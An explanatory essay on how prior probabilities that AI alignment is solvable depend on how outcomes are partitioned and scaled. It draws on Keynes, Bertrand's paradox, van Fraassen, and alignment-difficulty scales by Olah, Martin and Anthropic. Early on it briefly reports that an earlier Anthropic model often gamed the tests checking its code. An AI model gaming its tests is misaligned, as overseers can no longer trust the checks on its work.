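# Is AI alignment solvable? How the prior probability depends on how the outcomes are divided

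## What does it mean to be fifty-fifty on whether alignment can be solved?

AI alignment is the task of making artificial intelligence systems, including systems more capable than people, reliably act as intended. Researchers disagree about whether this can be done. A person who knows too little to take a side may settle on fifty-fifty, giving equal probability to "alignment is solvable" and "alignment is unsolvable". This judgement needs a reason for choosing one half over any other number and a definite meaning for "solvable", even though it favours neither answer and seems to require no knowledge of the subject.

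The task is hard because of how developers build these systems. Instead of writing out a language model's behaviour rule by rule, they train it on huge amounts of text, then adjust it with examples, written principles and people's ratings of its answers. They hope the intended behaviour will carry over to situations the training never covered, but sometimes it does not. Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, recalls in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that one of the company's earlier models often gamed the tests that checked its code. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds to its definition of alignment that systems must keep doing what people want as they become more capable. People can currently read and follow what a model produces, but Leike expects that many current methods will no longer work in the same way once models act in ways people don't understand.

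People act on probabilities of this kind. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) calculated what share of its yearly income a society should spend on lowering the risk that AI kills everyone, whether through misuse or through a misaligned system. One input is the fraction of that risk that spending could remove. Jones sets it at 0.5 and, in simulations, draws it uniformly between 0 and 1, as someone with no information about it might. The baseline recommendation is 15.8% of GDP. In the equation for optimal spending, the removable fraction appears only as a multiplier of the risk, so halving the fraction has the same effect as halving the risk. Jones gets 8.3% for a halved risk, so lowering the fraction from 0.5 to 0.25 would also cut the recommended spending by nearly half.

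Similar estimates matter in deciding whether to slow AI development. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks how long people now alive should want to wait for AI that far exceeds human ability. In his model, the answer depends heavily on how likely a catastrophe would be if developers launched such a system immediately, and on how fast safety work reduces that risk. Higher initial risk justifies a longer wait, usually of a few years. But if safety work makes almost no progress, waiting does little to reduce the risk, and the best choice in the model is to launch early or, if the initial risk is extreme, never to launch. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who wants to slow the race, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that delay would give society "more time to solve the various problems" that superintelligence poses. This is a reason to delay only to the extent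 that more time would help solve those problems.

### Credence, partitions and the principle of indifference

A credence is a degree of belief on a scale from 0 (certainty that a statement is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). Someone whose credence in "alignment is solvable" is 0.5 should be as willing to bet on it as on a fair coin landing heads. A credence of 0.5 reflects the person's information, and the question can still have a definite answer. For example, the billionth decimal digit of pi is either even or odd, but a person who has not looked it up can reasonably have a credence of 0.5 that it is even.

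Some people object to putting numbers on questions like this one. A 40% chance of drawing a white ball from an urn has a clear meaning because anyone can draw repeatedly and count the results, but nobody can rerun the history of AI. The blogger Scott Alexander replies, in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, that people who often use probabilities for one-off events tend to be well calibrated, meaning that the things they call 20% likely happen about 20% of the time. He sees a percentage as a more precise way of saying things like "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

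A prior is the credence a person holds before taking some particular evidence into account. It can still reflect earlier evidence, as when a researcher about to read a new experiment draws on everything they have already read. The fifty-fifty judgement about alignment is an extreme case, because it is supposed to come before any evidence on the subject.

Assigning a probability without evidence requires a list of outcomes and a rule for dividing credence among them. The list must be a partition, meaning that exactly one of its entries, or cells, must be true. For a single throw of a die, the six faces form a partition. "An even number" and "a number above three" do not, since a four makes both true and a one makes neither true. The usual rule is the principle of indifference, under which outcomes get equal credence when there is no reason to favor one over another. Each face of the die then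 gets 1/6, and an even number gets 1/6 + 1/6 + 1/6 = 1/2. Someone who had seen this die land on six in 300 of 1,000 throws would have a reason to favor six, so the principle would no longer apply.

The idea is about as old as the mathematical theory of probability. Most writers credit it to Laplace, but the history *The Principle of Indifference* traces it back to Jacob Bernoulli's *Ars conjectandi* (1713). Bernoulli considered an urn with a known number of balls of each colour and called every ball equally likely to be drawn, because he saw no reason why one should come out more readily than another. His nephew Daniel Bernoulli stated the idea more generally in 1738.

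Laplace then used it to define probability as the number of cases favourable to an event divided by the number of all possible cases. In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814), he warned that this works only if the cases are equally possible. If they aren't, one must first work out how possible each one is, which he considered one of the most delicate steps in the theory. By equally possible cases he meant those "we may be equally undecided about", so whether cases count as equally possible depends on what the person knows. Johannes von Kries gave the rule its first name, the principle of insufficient reason, in 1886. John Maynard Keynes renamed it the principle of indifference in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), which is still the usual name.

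If we partition the outcomes into two cells, "solvable" and "unsolvable", and have no reason to prefer either, each gets a probability of 1/2. A prior that gives 1/n to each of n cells to express a lack of knowledge is called an ignorance prior. Alexander endorses the two-cell version in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, an essay on the risk of human extinction from AI. His example is the nonsense question "are bloxors greeblic?", and he holds that anyone totally uncertain about the answer to such a question should give "yes" a probability of 50%.

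In his defence of non-frequentist probabilities, Alexander says that a person with zero knowledge of whether AI could destroy the world should be at 50%, but he does not think anybody is in that position. He says most people balk at 50% because they know a good deal, starting with the fact that most technologies have not destroyed the world. Similarly, anyone who understands the question of alignment has probably heard that capable people have worked on it for years without solving it, and that their methods work to some degree on present systems. Complete ignorance is therefore an idealisation, though a newcomer who cannot tell whether such facts make a solution more or less likely may be close to it.

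### A half from evidence and a half from ignorance

Two people can both say "fifty-fifty" on the basis of very different evidence. Suppose someone has tossed one coin 10,000 times and counted 5,012 heads. A second coin has the same face on both sides, but we don't know whether that face is heads or tails. A sensible person would have a credence of about 0.5 that the next toss of either coin will come up heads.

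If each coin is then tossed once and both land heads, the credence for the first coin hardly changes, because one toss adds almost nothing to the earlier 10,000. The credence for the trick coin jumps from 0.5 to 1, because a single head proves that both faces are heads. The number alone didn't show this difference before the toss. Alexander doesn't see that as a flaw. In his view, a probability gives the balance between outcomes, and anyone who wants to know how much information it is based on can ask.

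A researcher who has spent ten years on alignment and finds the arguments on each side equally strong may report a probability of 0.5 that it can be solved, and so may someone who has just heard of the problem. One new result should usually change the researcher's estimate only a little, but it could reasonably change the newcomer's a lot.

The coin's probability rests on the count of 5,012 heads, a fact about the coin that stays the same however anyone describes the possible results. The newcomer has no such count and arrives at one half because the list has two entries and there is no reason to prefer either. The die is an intermediate case. Even if nobody has thrown it, a person who can see that it is a regular cube knows something about how its faces compare. Nobody has inspected "solvable" and "unsolvable" and found them alike in that way.

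### Three things "solvable" can mean

A person can also be fifty-fifty on one claim about alignment and nowhere near it on another that goes by almost the same words.

The weakest claim is that alignment is solvable in principle, meaning that some method would achieve it, even if finding that method took ten thousand years. *What do you mean with alignment is solvable in principle*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes researchers for typically asserting this in one confident sentence, with at most a loose analogy, although the whole field depends on it, since looking for a method is a waste of time if none exists.

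A stronger claim is that alignment is solvable within a budget, meaning that people can find such a method with a stated amount of effort or by a stated date. A LessWrong post, *How hard a problem is alignment?*, treats difficulty this way, as an amount of work to estimate. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on the subject, has said explicitly that his pessimism is about the budget. In a 2022 passage quoted in *The Control Problem*, he describes his list of dangers as things "we are not on course to solve in practice in time", and adds that he is not making the much stronger claim that they are impossible to solve in principle. Someone could fully share his pessimism and still assign a probability of 0.99 to alignment being solvable in principle.

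The budget has to be part of the claim. "Solvable with ten more years of work by today's researchers" and "solvable with a century of work by a field a hundred times larger" are different claims, and the second is at least as likely as the first. Someone who is fifty-fifty on "solvable within a budget" but hasn't specified the budget doesn't have a definite belief yet.

The strongest of the three claims is that alignment is actually solved, meaning that developers have found a method that works and have applied it to the systems they run. Leike thinks that the problem increasingly looks solvable, but he cautions, "Just because a problem is solvable, this doesn't mean it's solved." He adds that knowing how to align models is not enough, because what matters is whether they are aligned. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell also thinks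 that safe, aligned AI is possible, but that companies will not deliver it without regulation.

If developers have solved alignment by 2040, then it was solvable by 2040, and if it was solvable by 2040, it was solvable in principle. Credence in a stronger claim therefore can't exceed credence in a weaker one. Suppose, for illustration, that a person has a credence of 0.9 that a method exists, 0.6 that people could find it by 2040 if it exists, and 0.7 that they will find and use it by then if they could. The person's credence is then 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 in "solvable by 2040" and 0.54 × 0.7 = 0.378 in "solved by 2040". Asked whether alignment can be solved, this person could honestly answer "ninety percent", "about fifty-fifty" or "probably not", depending on which claim they took the question to be about.

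The decisions described earlier depend mostly on the second and third claims. A funder wants to know how much another billion dollars would raise the chance of success, and someone who favours a slowdown needs to know how much another ten years would change it. The probability that alignment is solvable in principle limits how high that chance can go, but it doesn't determine how much difference the money or the time would make.

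### Changing the question and changing the list

When two people give different probabilities that "alignment is solvable", or one person gives different probabilities on different days, they may mean different things by "solvable". For example, in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) accepts that developers can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions, but rules out a general guarantee that a complex system will stay aligned across open-ended use. Such a guarantee is a much more demanding standard than reliably acting as intended. Someone could accept his whole argument and still think it likely that a method exists which would make AI systems reliable in practice, without a proof that they are.

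Großmann quotes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation that warns of extinction from AI, as calling for a halt to all AI development "until such a time as the alignment problem has been solved". The halt might end one day if "solved" means that developers have made their systems reliable, but it would be permanent if "solved" means that they have the general guarantee Großmann considers unattainable.

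The probability can also change while the meaning of "solvable" stays the same. Suppose "solvable" always means solvable in principle, but we divide the outcomes into three instead of two: solvable by methods researchers already know, solvable only by methods they have yet to discover, and unsolvable. Exactly one of these must be true, so they form a partition. A person with no reason to prefer any of the three gives each a probability of 1/3. The first two together make up "solvable", so its probability is now 2/3, up from 1/2 when there were two outcomes. A probability is partition-dependent when it changes for the same proposition because the outcomes are divided differently.

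The two kinds of shift differ in whether the statement could be true on one reading and false on the other. It could be with Großmann's sense of the word and the ordinary one, because developers might have a method that works every time even though no one can prove that it always will. This can't happen with the two lists. Alignment is solvable in the same possible worlds under both lists, and the person choosing between them has learned nothing new about AI.

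## Why does the number change when the outcomes are listed differently?

The rise from 1/2 to 2/3 comes from simple arithmetic. Suppose a partition has n cells and alignment is solvable in k of them. Each cell gets 1/n, and the probabilities of the k cells add up:

P(solvable) = k × 1/n = k/n

The probability depends only on how many of the listed outcomes are ways for alignment to be solvable and how many are ways for it to be unsolvable, and the person who writes the list decides both numbers. If they split "solvable" into nine kinds of solution and leave "unsolvable" whole, the probability that alignment is solvable is 9/10. It drops to 1/10 if they instead split "unsolvable" into nine kinds of obstacle and leave "solvable" whole. They can get any fraction strictly between 0 and 1 this way. For example, a list with 37 solvable outcomes and 63 unsolvable ones gives 37/100.

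### How the rule contradicts itself

A person who always uses the same list of outcomes has consistent probabilities, because they add up to 1. But the principle of indifference doesn't determine which list to use, and its condition, that there is no reason to favor one outcome over another, can hold for several lists at once.

The longer list has three claims: that present methods can solve alignment, that only new ones can, and that nothing can. Each claim is either true or false, and a newcomer who sees no reason to favour either answer gives each claim a probability of 1/2. These probabilities add up to 3/2, but they must add up to 1 because exactly one of the claims is true. With n such claims, the total is n/2, which equals 1 only when n is 2.

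Someone who bet according to credences like these would lose money. They would consider 50 cents a fair price for a bet that pays $1 if present methods can solve alignment, and for a similar bet on each of the other two claims. The three bets together cost $1.50 and exactly one pays out, so the buyer loses 50 cents whatever the truth about alignment.

Applying the rule to only one list removes the contradiction. The newcomer then needs a reason to choose the three-cell list over the two-cell list, and the principle doesn't provide one.

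### Keynes on books and countries

One of Keynes's classic examples of this problem in *A Treatise on Probability* is a book whose colour we know nothing about. If we assign "this book is red" a probability of 1/2 because of our ignorance, we must assign the same probability to "this book is black" and "this book is blue". We then have, in Keynes's words, "three exclusive alternatives all as likely as not".

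A defender of the principle could answer that we do know something relevant, which is that a book can't be two colours at once. Keynes replied that this is knowledge about colours, not about the book. If such knowledge were enough to block the principle, we could apply it only where we knew nothing about either the thing or the property, which would make the principle useless in practice. He also thought that counting the rival colours wouldn't help, because there is no limit to the number of alternatives to a given statement.

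In Scott Alexander's nonsense question, "are bloxors greeblic?", the reader knows almost nothing about either term. Keynes discussed an older, less extreme example, in which the economist William Stanley Jevons gave a probability of 1/2 to "A Platythliptic Coefficient is positive" because he thought no other number was reasonable. Keynes asked whether Jevons would have given the same probability to "A Platythliptic Coefficient is a perfect cube". Few numbers are perfect cubes, so 1/2 looks much too high. Keynes suspected that what Jevons knew about the word "positive" had influenced his choice of example. "Solvable" is also a familiar word, and anyone who understands it knows something about which problems people have managed to solve.

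Keynes drew another odd conclusion from giving a claim and a stronger version of it the same probability. If "this is red" and "this is a red book" both have a probability of 1/2, then the thing must be a book if it is red, since the probability that it is a book, given that it is red, is 1/2 divided by 1/2, or 1. Similarly, a newcomer who gives 1/2 to "alignment is solvable in principle" and 1/2 to "alignment is solvable by 2040" must be certain, despite knowing nothing about the subject, that alignment is solvable by 2040 if it is solvable at all.

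Keynes's example of the countries has the same structure as the two-cell and three-cell lists for alignment. If we know nothing about the areas or populations of countries, the principle of indifference makes a man as likely to live in Great Britain as in France, and as likely to live in Ireland as in France. He is then twice as likely to live in the British Isles as in France. But if we compare the British Isles with France directly, the principle makes them equally likely. If he must live in one of these places, the probability that he lives in the British Isles is 2/3 by the first method and 1/2 by the second.

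Keynes thought that the British Isles having two parts is no reason to expect more people to live there. Without evidence about the size of the parts, the number of names we know for them is not evidence of how many people live there. Similarly, being able to name two kinds of solution to alignment, existing and undiscovered, is not evidence that a solution exists.

### Keynes's repair

Keynes wanted to keep the principle but limit its use. He noticed that the contradictions arose when people counted several alternatives as one. "The British Isles" covers two countries, and "not red" covers black, blue and every other colour. He therefore proposed that the principle doesn't apply to a pair of alternatives if we know that either can be split into two more that have the same form as the original pair, cannot both be true, and are each possible on the evidence.

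Alternatives have the same form if they fill the same blank in a sentence, such as "the man lives in the country of ___". If we define "country" so that no country contains two others, no alternative can be split into others that fit the blank, and we can use the principle to give each country the same probability. The principle also applies to the six faces of a die, because each completes "the top face is ___" and none can be split into others. It doesn't apply to "six" and "not six", because "not six" can be split into five other faces. Keynes excluded such cases because he considered the difference in the number of parts to be relevant evidence that affects the two alternatives differently.

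"Solvable" and "unsolvable" fail the test as well. Keynes said explicitly that his rule doesn't apply to a choice between a proposition and its negation. The only form the two share is something like "it is true that ___", which is so loose that every alternative can be split. For example, "alignment is solvable" splits into "alignment is solvable and the billionth digit of pi is even" and "alignment is solvable and the billionth digit of pi is odd". Giving these two and "unsolvable" equal weight raises the probability that alignment is solvable from 1/2 to 2/3.

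The two cells about pi should each get half the probability of "solvable". But dividing that probability requires already having it, and the principle was supposed to provide it.

A tighter form might be "the easiest method that achieves alignment is ___". "Unsolvable" doesn't fit this blank, and most answers that do are families of methods that can be split into variants. Keynes accepted that we often can't get down to alternatives that split no further, and that when we can, the evidence may not support them equally. His repair avoids the contradiction about alignment by giving no number. Anyone who accepts it has to give up the fifty-fifty judgement or find another reason for it.

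Keynes thought the principle could decide between two lists in one kind of case. For example, an urn holds four balls, each either black or white. One list has five cells, one for each possible number of black balls from zero to four. The other has 16 (2 × 2 × 2 × 2), one for each way of colouring the individual balls. Keynes preferred the list of 16. Exactly two balls can be black in six ways, but exactly one can be black in only four, so treating those two outcomes as equally likely ignores something we know.

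Applied to alignment, this argument gives surprisingly optimistic results. Suppose, for illustration, that only four methods could possibly work, and each either works or fails. If we treat each possible number of working methods, from zero to four, as equally likely, the probability that alignment is solvable is 4/5, since only one of the five cases has no working method. Keynes's preferred count, which treats all 16 combinations of successes and failures as equally likely, gives 15/16. With ten possible methods, the two results are 10/11 and 1023/1024, so a person could become almost certain of success just by thinking of more methods to try.

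The two lists also differ in how much we learn from failure. Keynes pointed out that on his preferred list, we learn nothing about the other balls from seeing the colour of one. If nine of the ten methods had failed, the tenth would still have a 1/2 probability of working. On the list he rejected, that probability would have fallen to 1/11. For alignment methods, it seems much more sensible to learn something from nine failures, because the methods often rest on similar assumptions and could fail for the same reason. We have no reason to suspect such a common cause with the balls in an urn.

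### Lists from people who work on alignment

The lists so far are made up, but people who work on alignment have also divided the possibilities. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) places the difficulty of making advanced AI safe on a spectrum from very easy to impossible and divides it into three scenarios. In the optimistic scenario, techniques that existed in 2023 are largely sufficient. They include reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, and Constitutional AI, which has an AI system supply much of the feedback according to written principles. In the intermediate scenario, success is achievable but takes substantial scientific and engineering effort. In the pessimistic scenario, AI safety is "an essentially unsolvable problem", because people cannot control a system broadly more capable than they are or dictate its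 values. These scenarios are close to the three claims used above.

In the same year, Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, published a scale that compares the difficulty of alignment with that of other projects. Its five levels are trivial, steam engine, Apollo, P versus NP and impossible. Apollo was the American programme that landed people on the Moon. P versus NP is an open problem in mathematics, which asks whether a computer can efficiently solve every problem whose solutions it can efficiently check. Here it stands for something extremely hard. Only the last level means that alignment is unsolvable in principle.

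*Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (Martin, 2023) expands Olah's idea into a ten-level scale, sorted by the technique that would be enough to align AI powerful enough to transform society. At level 1, models turn out well without special effort. Human feedback is enough at level 2, and Constitutional AI at level 3. Levels 4 to 6 require stronger supervision, with help from AI at level 4, AI systems also doing research on supervision at level 5, and tools for inspecting a model's internal workings at level 6. Level 7 requires experiments on potentially catastrophic systems, level 8 requires theoretical understanding in advance, and level 9 requires abandoning deep learning, the technology behind current models. At level 10, alignment is impossible in principle.

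Equal weights for the cells of each list give these results:

| List | Cells | Cell where alignment is unsolvable | Probability of "solvable" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solvable or not | 2 | Unsolvable | 1/2 = 0.50 |
| Anthropic's scenarios | 3 | Pessimistic | 2/3 ≈ 0.67 |
| Olah's levels | 5 | Impossible | 4/5 = 0.80 |
| Martin's levels | 10 | Level 10 | 9/10 = 0.90 |

None of these sources proposed equal weights. Anthropic called a wide range of scenarios plausible but gave no probabilities. Martin warned in *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* that the scale shows only the order of the levels, and that the steps between them may be very unequal, with big jumps after levels 5 and 7. A 2024 follow-up, *How difficult is AI Alignment?*, gives four examples of how a person might spread probability over the ten levels. One, which the post associates with many AI companies, puts most of the probability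 on the easy levels. Another, typical of people who want to pause AI, puts most of it on the hardest. A third is more spread out, and the last has two peaks.

Most of the difference between 2/3 and 9/10 comes from how finely each list divides the intermediate cases. The techniques in Anthropic's optimistic scenario roughly match Martin's first three levels, so with equal weights the easy cases get nearly the same probability on both lists, 1/3 and 3/10. But Anthropic's single intermediate scenario roughly corresponds to six of Martin's levels, so the probability of the intermediate cases rises from 1/3 to 6/10, and the probability of impossibility falls from 1/3 to 1/10. Martin had a good reason to separate those six levels, because each calls for different research, but the need for different research isn't evidence that alignment is more likely to be solvable.

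The outcomes in a single document can be counted in more than one way. Within the intermediate scenario, Anthropic distinguishes "medium-easy" cases, where improving existing techniques makes a lot of progress, from "medium-hard" ones, where the best hope is to understand what happens inside a model. It also mentions a "near-pessimistic" scenario, in which the right response could be to halt AI progress while safety research continues. If we count these three separately, along with the optimistic and pessimistic scenarios, four of the five outcomes allow a solution in principle, and the prior probability rises from 2/3 to 4/5.

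Grouping the cells also changes the number. *How difficult is AI Alignment?* discusses Martin's levels in three groups: 1 to 3, 4 to 7, and 8 to 10. Someone could give each group a probability of 1/3 and divide it equally among the group's levels. Level 10 would then get 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, so "solvable" would get 8/9 instead of 9/10, even though the ten cells are the same.

More cells always meant a higher probability of success because all three published lists have a single cell for impossibility. A single cell fits the purpose of the lists. Anthropic chose scenarios with different implications for its work, and impossibility has one main implication, which is not to build very advanced AI. Martin sorted by the technique that would be enough to solve alignment, and an impossible problem has no such technique.

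Someone more interested in the obstacles could just as easily divide the "unsolvable" outcome and leave "solvable" as one. Martin's description of level 10 mentions that alignment might be incoherent as a goal. In Anthropic's pessimistic scenario, the goal is coherent but nobody can instil it in a more capable system. Großmann's objection suggests a third case, in which developers can instil the goal but can't make it last. We can list these as three ways for alignment to be unsolvable, assign each possible world to the first obstacle that applies, and add "solvable" as a fourth outcome. Equal weights then give alignment a 1/4 chance of being solvable.

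### How Hubinger spreads belief over Olah's levels

Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, used Olah's scale in November 2025 without treating the levels as equally likely. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he argues that the Apollo level is "still very possible" and that researchers have little evidence to rule it out. He is "somewhat skeptical" of the P versus NP level, though he thinks the difficulty could be close to it. He describes his position as close to the one Olah's chart labels as Anthropic's, with substantial probability on the hard levels. He doesn't give a percentage for any level, although he estimates some of the separate threats that could make alignment fail.

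His reasons come from observations of AI systems. Hubinger considers most current language models fairly well aligned, and expects that developers could handle alignment if they only had to train away bad behaviour they can easily detect. He places that case at the trivial or steam engine level. But people can still check what current models do by reading their output, and developers have done little training on long tasks that reward gaining resources and power. He thinks the hardest parts of the problem have therefore barely been tested, so success so far is weaker evidence about them than it seems. Another researcher could interpret this evidence differently, but adding a sixth level to Olah's scale would give neither of them a reason to change their mind.

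### When the proposition changes instead

If the five levels of Olah's scale are weighted equally and P versus NP counts as a level at which alignment is solvable, the probability that alignment is solvable is 4/5. Someone could object that a problem that hard is unsolvable in practice and count that level as a failure, which lowers the probability to 3/5.

This drop comes from a change in the claim itself, unlike the changes in the table. Each of the five levels still has a probability of 1/5, but the claim is now that alignment can be solved within a certain budget, which is too small for a problem as hard as P versus NP. A person can consistently assign 4/5 to the old claim and 3/5 to the new one.

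Martin's scale has a similar ambiguity. Only level 10 is impossible in principle, but *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* marks the hardest cases with a colour that means alignment is "probably impossible in practice, if not in principle". Someone who counted levels 8 to 10 as practical failures would get 7/10 instead of 9/10. As with Olah's scale, the lower figure is the probability of solving alignment within a budget.

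Readers disagree about how much work Olah's labels stand for. The post *How hard a problem is alignment?* compares person-years of effort and concludes that alignment is harder than the steam engine but probably easier than Apollo. It counts only the work of making steam engines safe, not the work of making them powerful. A commenter on *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* took the steam engine label to mean roughly today's training and testing techniques, or others of similar difficulty. Alignment is solvable on either reading, so the disagreement doesn't change the count of solvable levels, but it could matter a great deal to someone with a small budget.

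The effort a label refers to can also change over time. In June 2026, *Respect the P v NP Problem* asked whether recent progress in AI-written proofs would extend to P versus NP. If AI greatly reduced the effort needed to solve such problems, and did the same for alignment, a level that seemed beyond the budget in 2023 could fit within the same budget. The probability of "solvable within a budget" would then return from 3/5 to 4/5, this time because of a fact about the world.

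## What happens when difficulty is a matter of degree?

Olah's five levels and Martin's ten divide up a continuous scale of difficulty. Finding a method for alignment might take 40 researcher-years (a researcher-year is one person's work for a year), or 40.5, or 41. The problem's difficulty, D, is the amount of effort needed to solve it, which nobody knows in advance. Someone with no idea of D's value might hope to treat all possible values alike, and so avoid arguing about how many levels to list.

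But a continuous quantity like D has no natural cells. Keynes's repair relied on alternatives that don't split into others of the same form, such as the faces of a die. A range from 40 to 41 researcher-years splits into two halves, and each half can be split again without end. Giving every exact value the same probability doesn't work either. There are infinitely many values, so if each gets more than zero, the total is infinite, and if each gets zero, we learn nothing about how likely D is to fall within a given range. The usual solution is a uniform prior, which gives equal probabilities to ranges of equal length. D is then as likely to lie between 40 and 50 as between 50 and 60. However, ranges of equal length on one scale can have different lengths on another.

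### The cube factory

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen (1989), in *Indifference*, illustrated this with a factory that makes iron cubes with edges up to 2 cm long. We know nothing else about the factory and want the probability that a cube has an edge of at most 1 cm. The possible lengths run from 0 to 2 cm, so a uniform prior over length gives 1/2. The cubes with edges of at most 1 cm are also the cubes with face areas of at most 1 square centimetre. The possible areas run from 0 to 4 square centimetres, so a uniform prior over area gives the same cubes a probability of 1/4. They are also the cubes with volumes of at most 1 cubic centimetre. The possible volumes run from 0 to 8 cubic centimetres, so a uniform prior over volume gives them a probability of 1/8.

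They differ because squaring and cubing stretch the upper part of the scale more than the lower part. The area of a face grows by 1 square centimetre as the edge grows from 0 to 1 cm, and by 3 square centimetres as the edge grows from 1 to 2 cm.

A general rule converts a prior from one scale to another. It uses probability density, which is the probability per unit of a quantity. A uniform prior over edges from 0 to 2 cm has a density of 1/2 per centimetre, since a total probability of 1 covers 2 cm. Now let x and y be two ways of measuring the same thing, with densities p(x) and q(y). A tiny range dx on one scale corresponds to a tiny range dy on the other. The two ranges contain the same cubes, so they must have the same probability:

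q(y) × |dy| = p(x) × |dx|, and therefore q(y) = p(x) × |dx/dy|

The vertical bars remove the minus sign that appears when y falls as x rises. For the area a = x², x = √a and dx/da = 1/(2√a). The uniform density of 1/2 over edge lengths therefore becomes 1/2 × 1/(2√a) = 1/(4√a) over areas, which falls as the area grows. The probability that the area is between 0 and 1 square centimetre is 1/2, but the probability that it is between 3 and 4 is only about 0.13.

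A prior that is uniform over x is also uniform over y only if dx/dy is constant. This is true when we switch from centimetres to inches, but not when we switch from edge lengths to areas.

### Wine and water

Someone could object that a cube's edge is more basic than its area or volume, so the answer should be 1/2. A basic quantity is harder to find in a puzzle about a mixture of wine and water. *A Maximum Entropy Resolution to the Wine/Water Paradox* (Parker and Jeynes, 2023) traces this puzzle to Richard von Mises in 1928. In van Fraassen's version, a glass holds 10 cc of liquid, including at least 1 cc each of wine and water. How likely is it that at least 5 cc is water?

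Water makes up between 0.1 and 0.9 of the total, and we want the probability that it makes up at least 0.5. A uniform prior over this share gives (0.9 − 0.5)/(0.9 − 0.1) = 1/2.

We could also describe the glass by its ratio of wine to water, which lies between 1/9 and 9. At least half the liquid is water when this ratio is at most 1, so a uniform prior over the ratio gives (1 − 1/9)/(9 − 1/9) = 1/10. The ratio of water to wine also lies between 1/9 and 9, but at least half the liquid is water when this ratio is at least 1. A uniform prior over that ratio gives (9 − 1)/(9 − 1/9) = 9/10.

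Inverting the ratio therefore raises the probability from 10% to 90%, although we have learned nothing about the glass. Most of the scale from 1/9 to 9 lies above 1, so a uniform prior over either ratio favours mixtures with more of whichever liquid comes first in the ratio.

### Bertrand's chord

The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published the most famous of these puzzles in the late 1880s. A chord is a straight line between two points on a circle. Draw an equilateral triangle inside the circle, with its corners on the circumference, and then draw a chord at random. How likely is the chord to be longer than a side of the triangle? Three methods give three answers:

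- **1/3.** Choose one end of the chord and turn the triangle so that one corner lies there. The corners divide the circumference into three equal arcs. The chord is longer than a side if its other end falls on the arc opposite the chosen corner.
- **1/2.** Choose a radius and a point along it, then draw the chord that crosses the radius at that point at a right angle. The chord is longer than a side if the point lies on the inner half of the radius.
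- **1/4.** Choose a point anywhere inside the circle and draw the chord with that point as its midpoint. The chord is longer than a side if the point falls within a smaller circle with the same centre and half the radius, which has a quarter of the area.

Bertrand thought his paradox arose because "choose at random" is not a sufficient instruction when there are infinitely many possible cases. Churchill and Williams (2026), in *A Discretization of Bertrand's Paradox*, replaced the infinite set of chords with finite sets and still got different answers. In one construction, they place evenly spaced points around the circle and draw every chord between them. With 100 points, exactly 1/3 of the chords (1,650 of 4,950) are longer than a side of the inscribed equilateral triangle. In another, they draw evenly spaced radii and use evenly spaced points on each as the midpoints of chords. With 100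 radii and 99 points on each, 49.5% of the chords (4,900 of 9,900) are longer than a side, and the share approaches 1/2 as the number of points grows.

Every chord within each set is equally likely, and neither set was designed to favour long chords. But the two sets contain different proportions of long chords, just as the published scales of alignment difficulty contain different proportions of levels at which alignment is solvable.

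The puzzle would go away if there were good reasons to reject all but one of the methods. In *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference* (2007), the philosopher Nicholas Shackel rejects the midpoint method because it gives a probability of zero to drawing any diameter at all. All diameters have the same midpoint, the centre of the circle. But this objection applies equally to the other two methods, which also give diameters a probability of zero. The probability is zero that two random points on the circumference are exactly opposite each other, or that a random point on a radius is exactly at the centre.

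### One budget and three chances of success

Suppose, for illustration, that D lies somewhere between 1 and 10,000 researcher-years and that 100 researcher-years are available. Alignment is solvable within this budget if D is at most 100. A person who knows nothing else about D could apply a uniform prior to D itself, to its logarithm, or to the speed 1/D, which is the share of the problem that one researcher-year of work would complete. Using logarithms to base 10, the results are:

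| Uniform prior over | Sum | Chance of success | Density over D | Median D (researcher-years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | (100 − 1)/(10,000 − 1) | about 1% | constant | about 5,000 |
| log D | (2 − 0)/(4 − 0) | 50% | proportional to 1/D | 100 |
| 1/D | (1 − 0.01)/(1 − 0.0001) | about 99% | proportional to 1/D² | about 2 |

The densities follow from the change-of-variables rule. For example, if speed is s = 1/D, where D is difficulty, then |ds/dD| = 1/D², so a uniform prior over speed becomes a density over difficulty proportional to 1/D².

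Under a uniform prior over D, the solution is as likely to come in the 9,000th researcher-year as in the 90th. Since nine-tenths of the range lies above 1,000, the person must be 90% sure that alignment takes more than 1,000 researcher-years. A uniform prior over speed instead gives a 90% probability that alignment takes less than ten researcher-years. In general, a prior that is flat on one scale can be highly informative on another (*The Bayesian Way*, 2025).

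A uniform prior over log D, called a log-uniform prior, gives every doubling of D the same probability, about 7.5% here. The ranges 1 to 10, 10 to 100, 100 to 1,000 and 1,000 to 10,000 each get a probability of 1/4. This prior assumes ignorance of D's order of magnitude, which may be closer to what people mean when they say they have no idea how hard a problem is. Some models of research use the same assumption.

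The 50% in the table comes from 100 being halfway between 1 and 10,000 on a logarithmic scale, not from giving "solvable" and "unsolvable" half the probability each. With 1,000 researcher-years available, the log-uniform prior would give 75%.

The choice of scale also affects how much extra effort seems to be worth. Doubling the budget from 100 to 200 researcher-years raises the chance of success by about 1 percentage point with a uniform prior over D, 7.5 points with a log-uniform prior, and half a point with a uniform prior over speed. Funders who agree on the facts but use different scales could therefore disagree about whether to pay for the extra 100 researcher-years.

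All three calculations assume that alignment is solvable in principle, because D can't exceed 10,000. Someone who gives that assumption a probability of 0.5 would have to halve the results, to about 0.5%, 25% and 49.5%. Extending the speed scale down to zero wouldn't account for this doubt, because "unsolvable" would then be a speed of exactly zero, and a uniform prior gives any single point a probability of zero.

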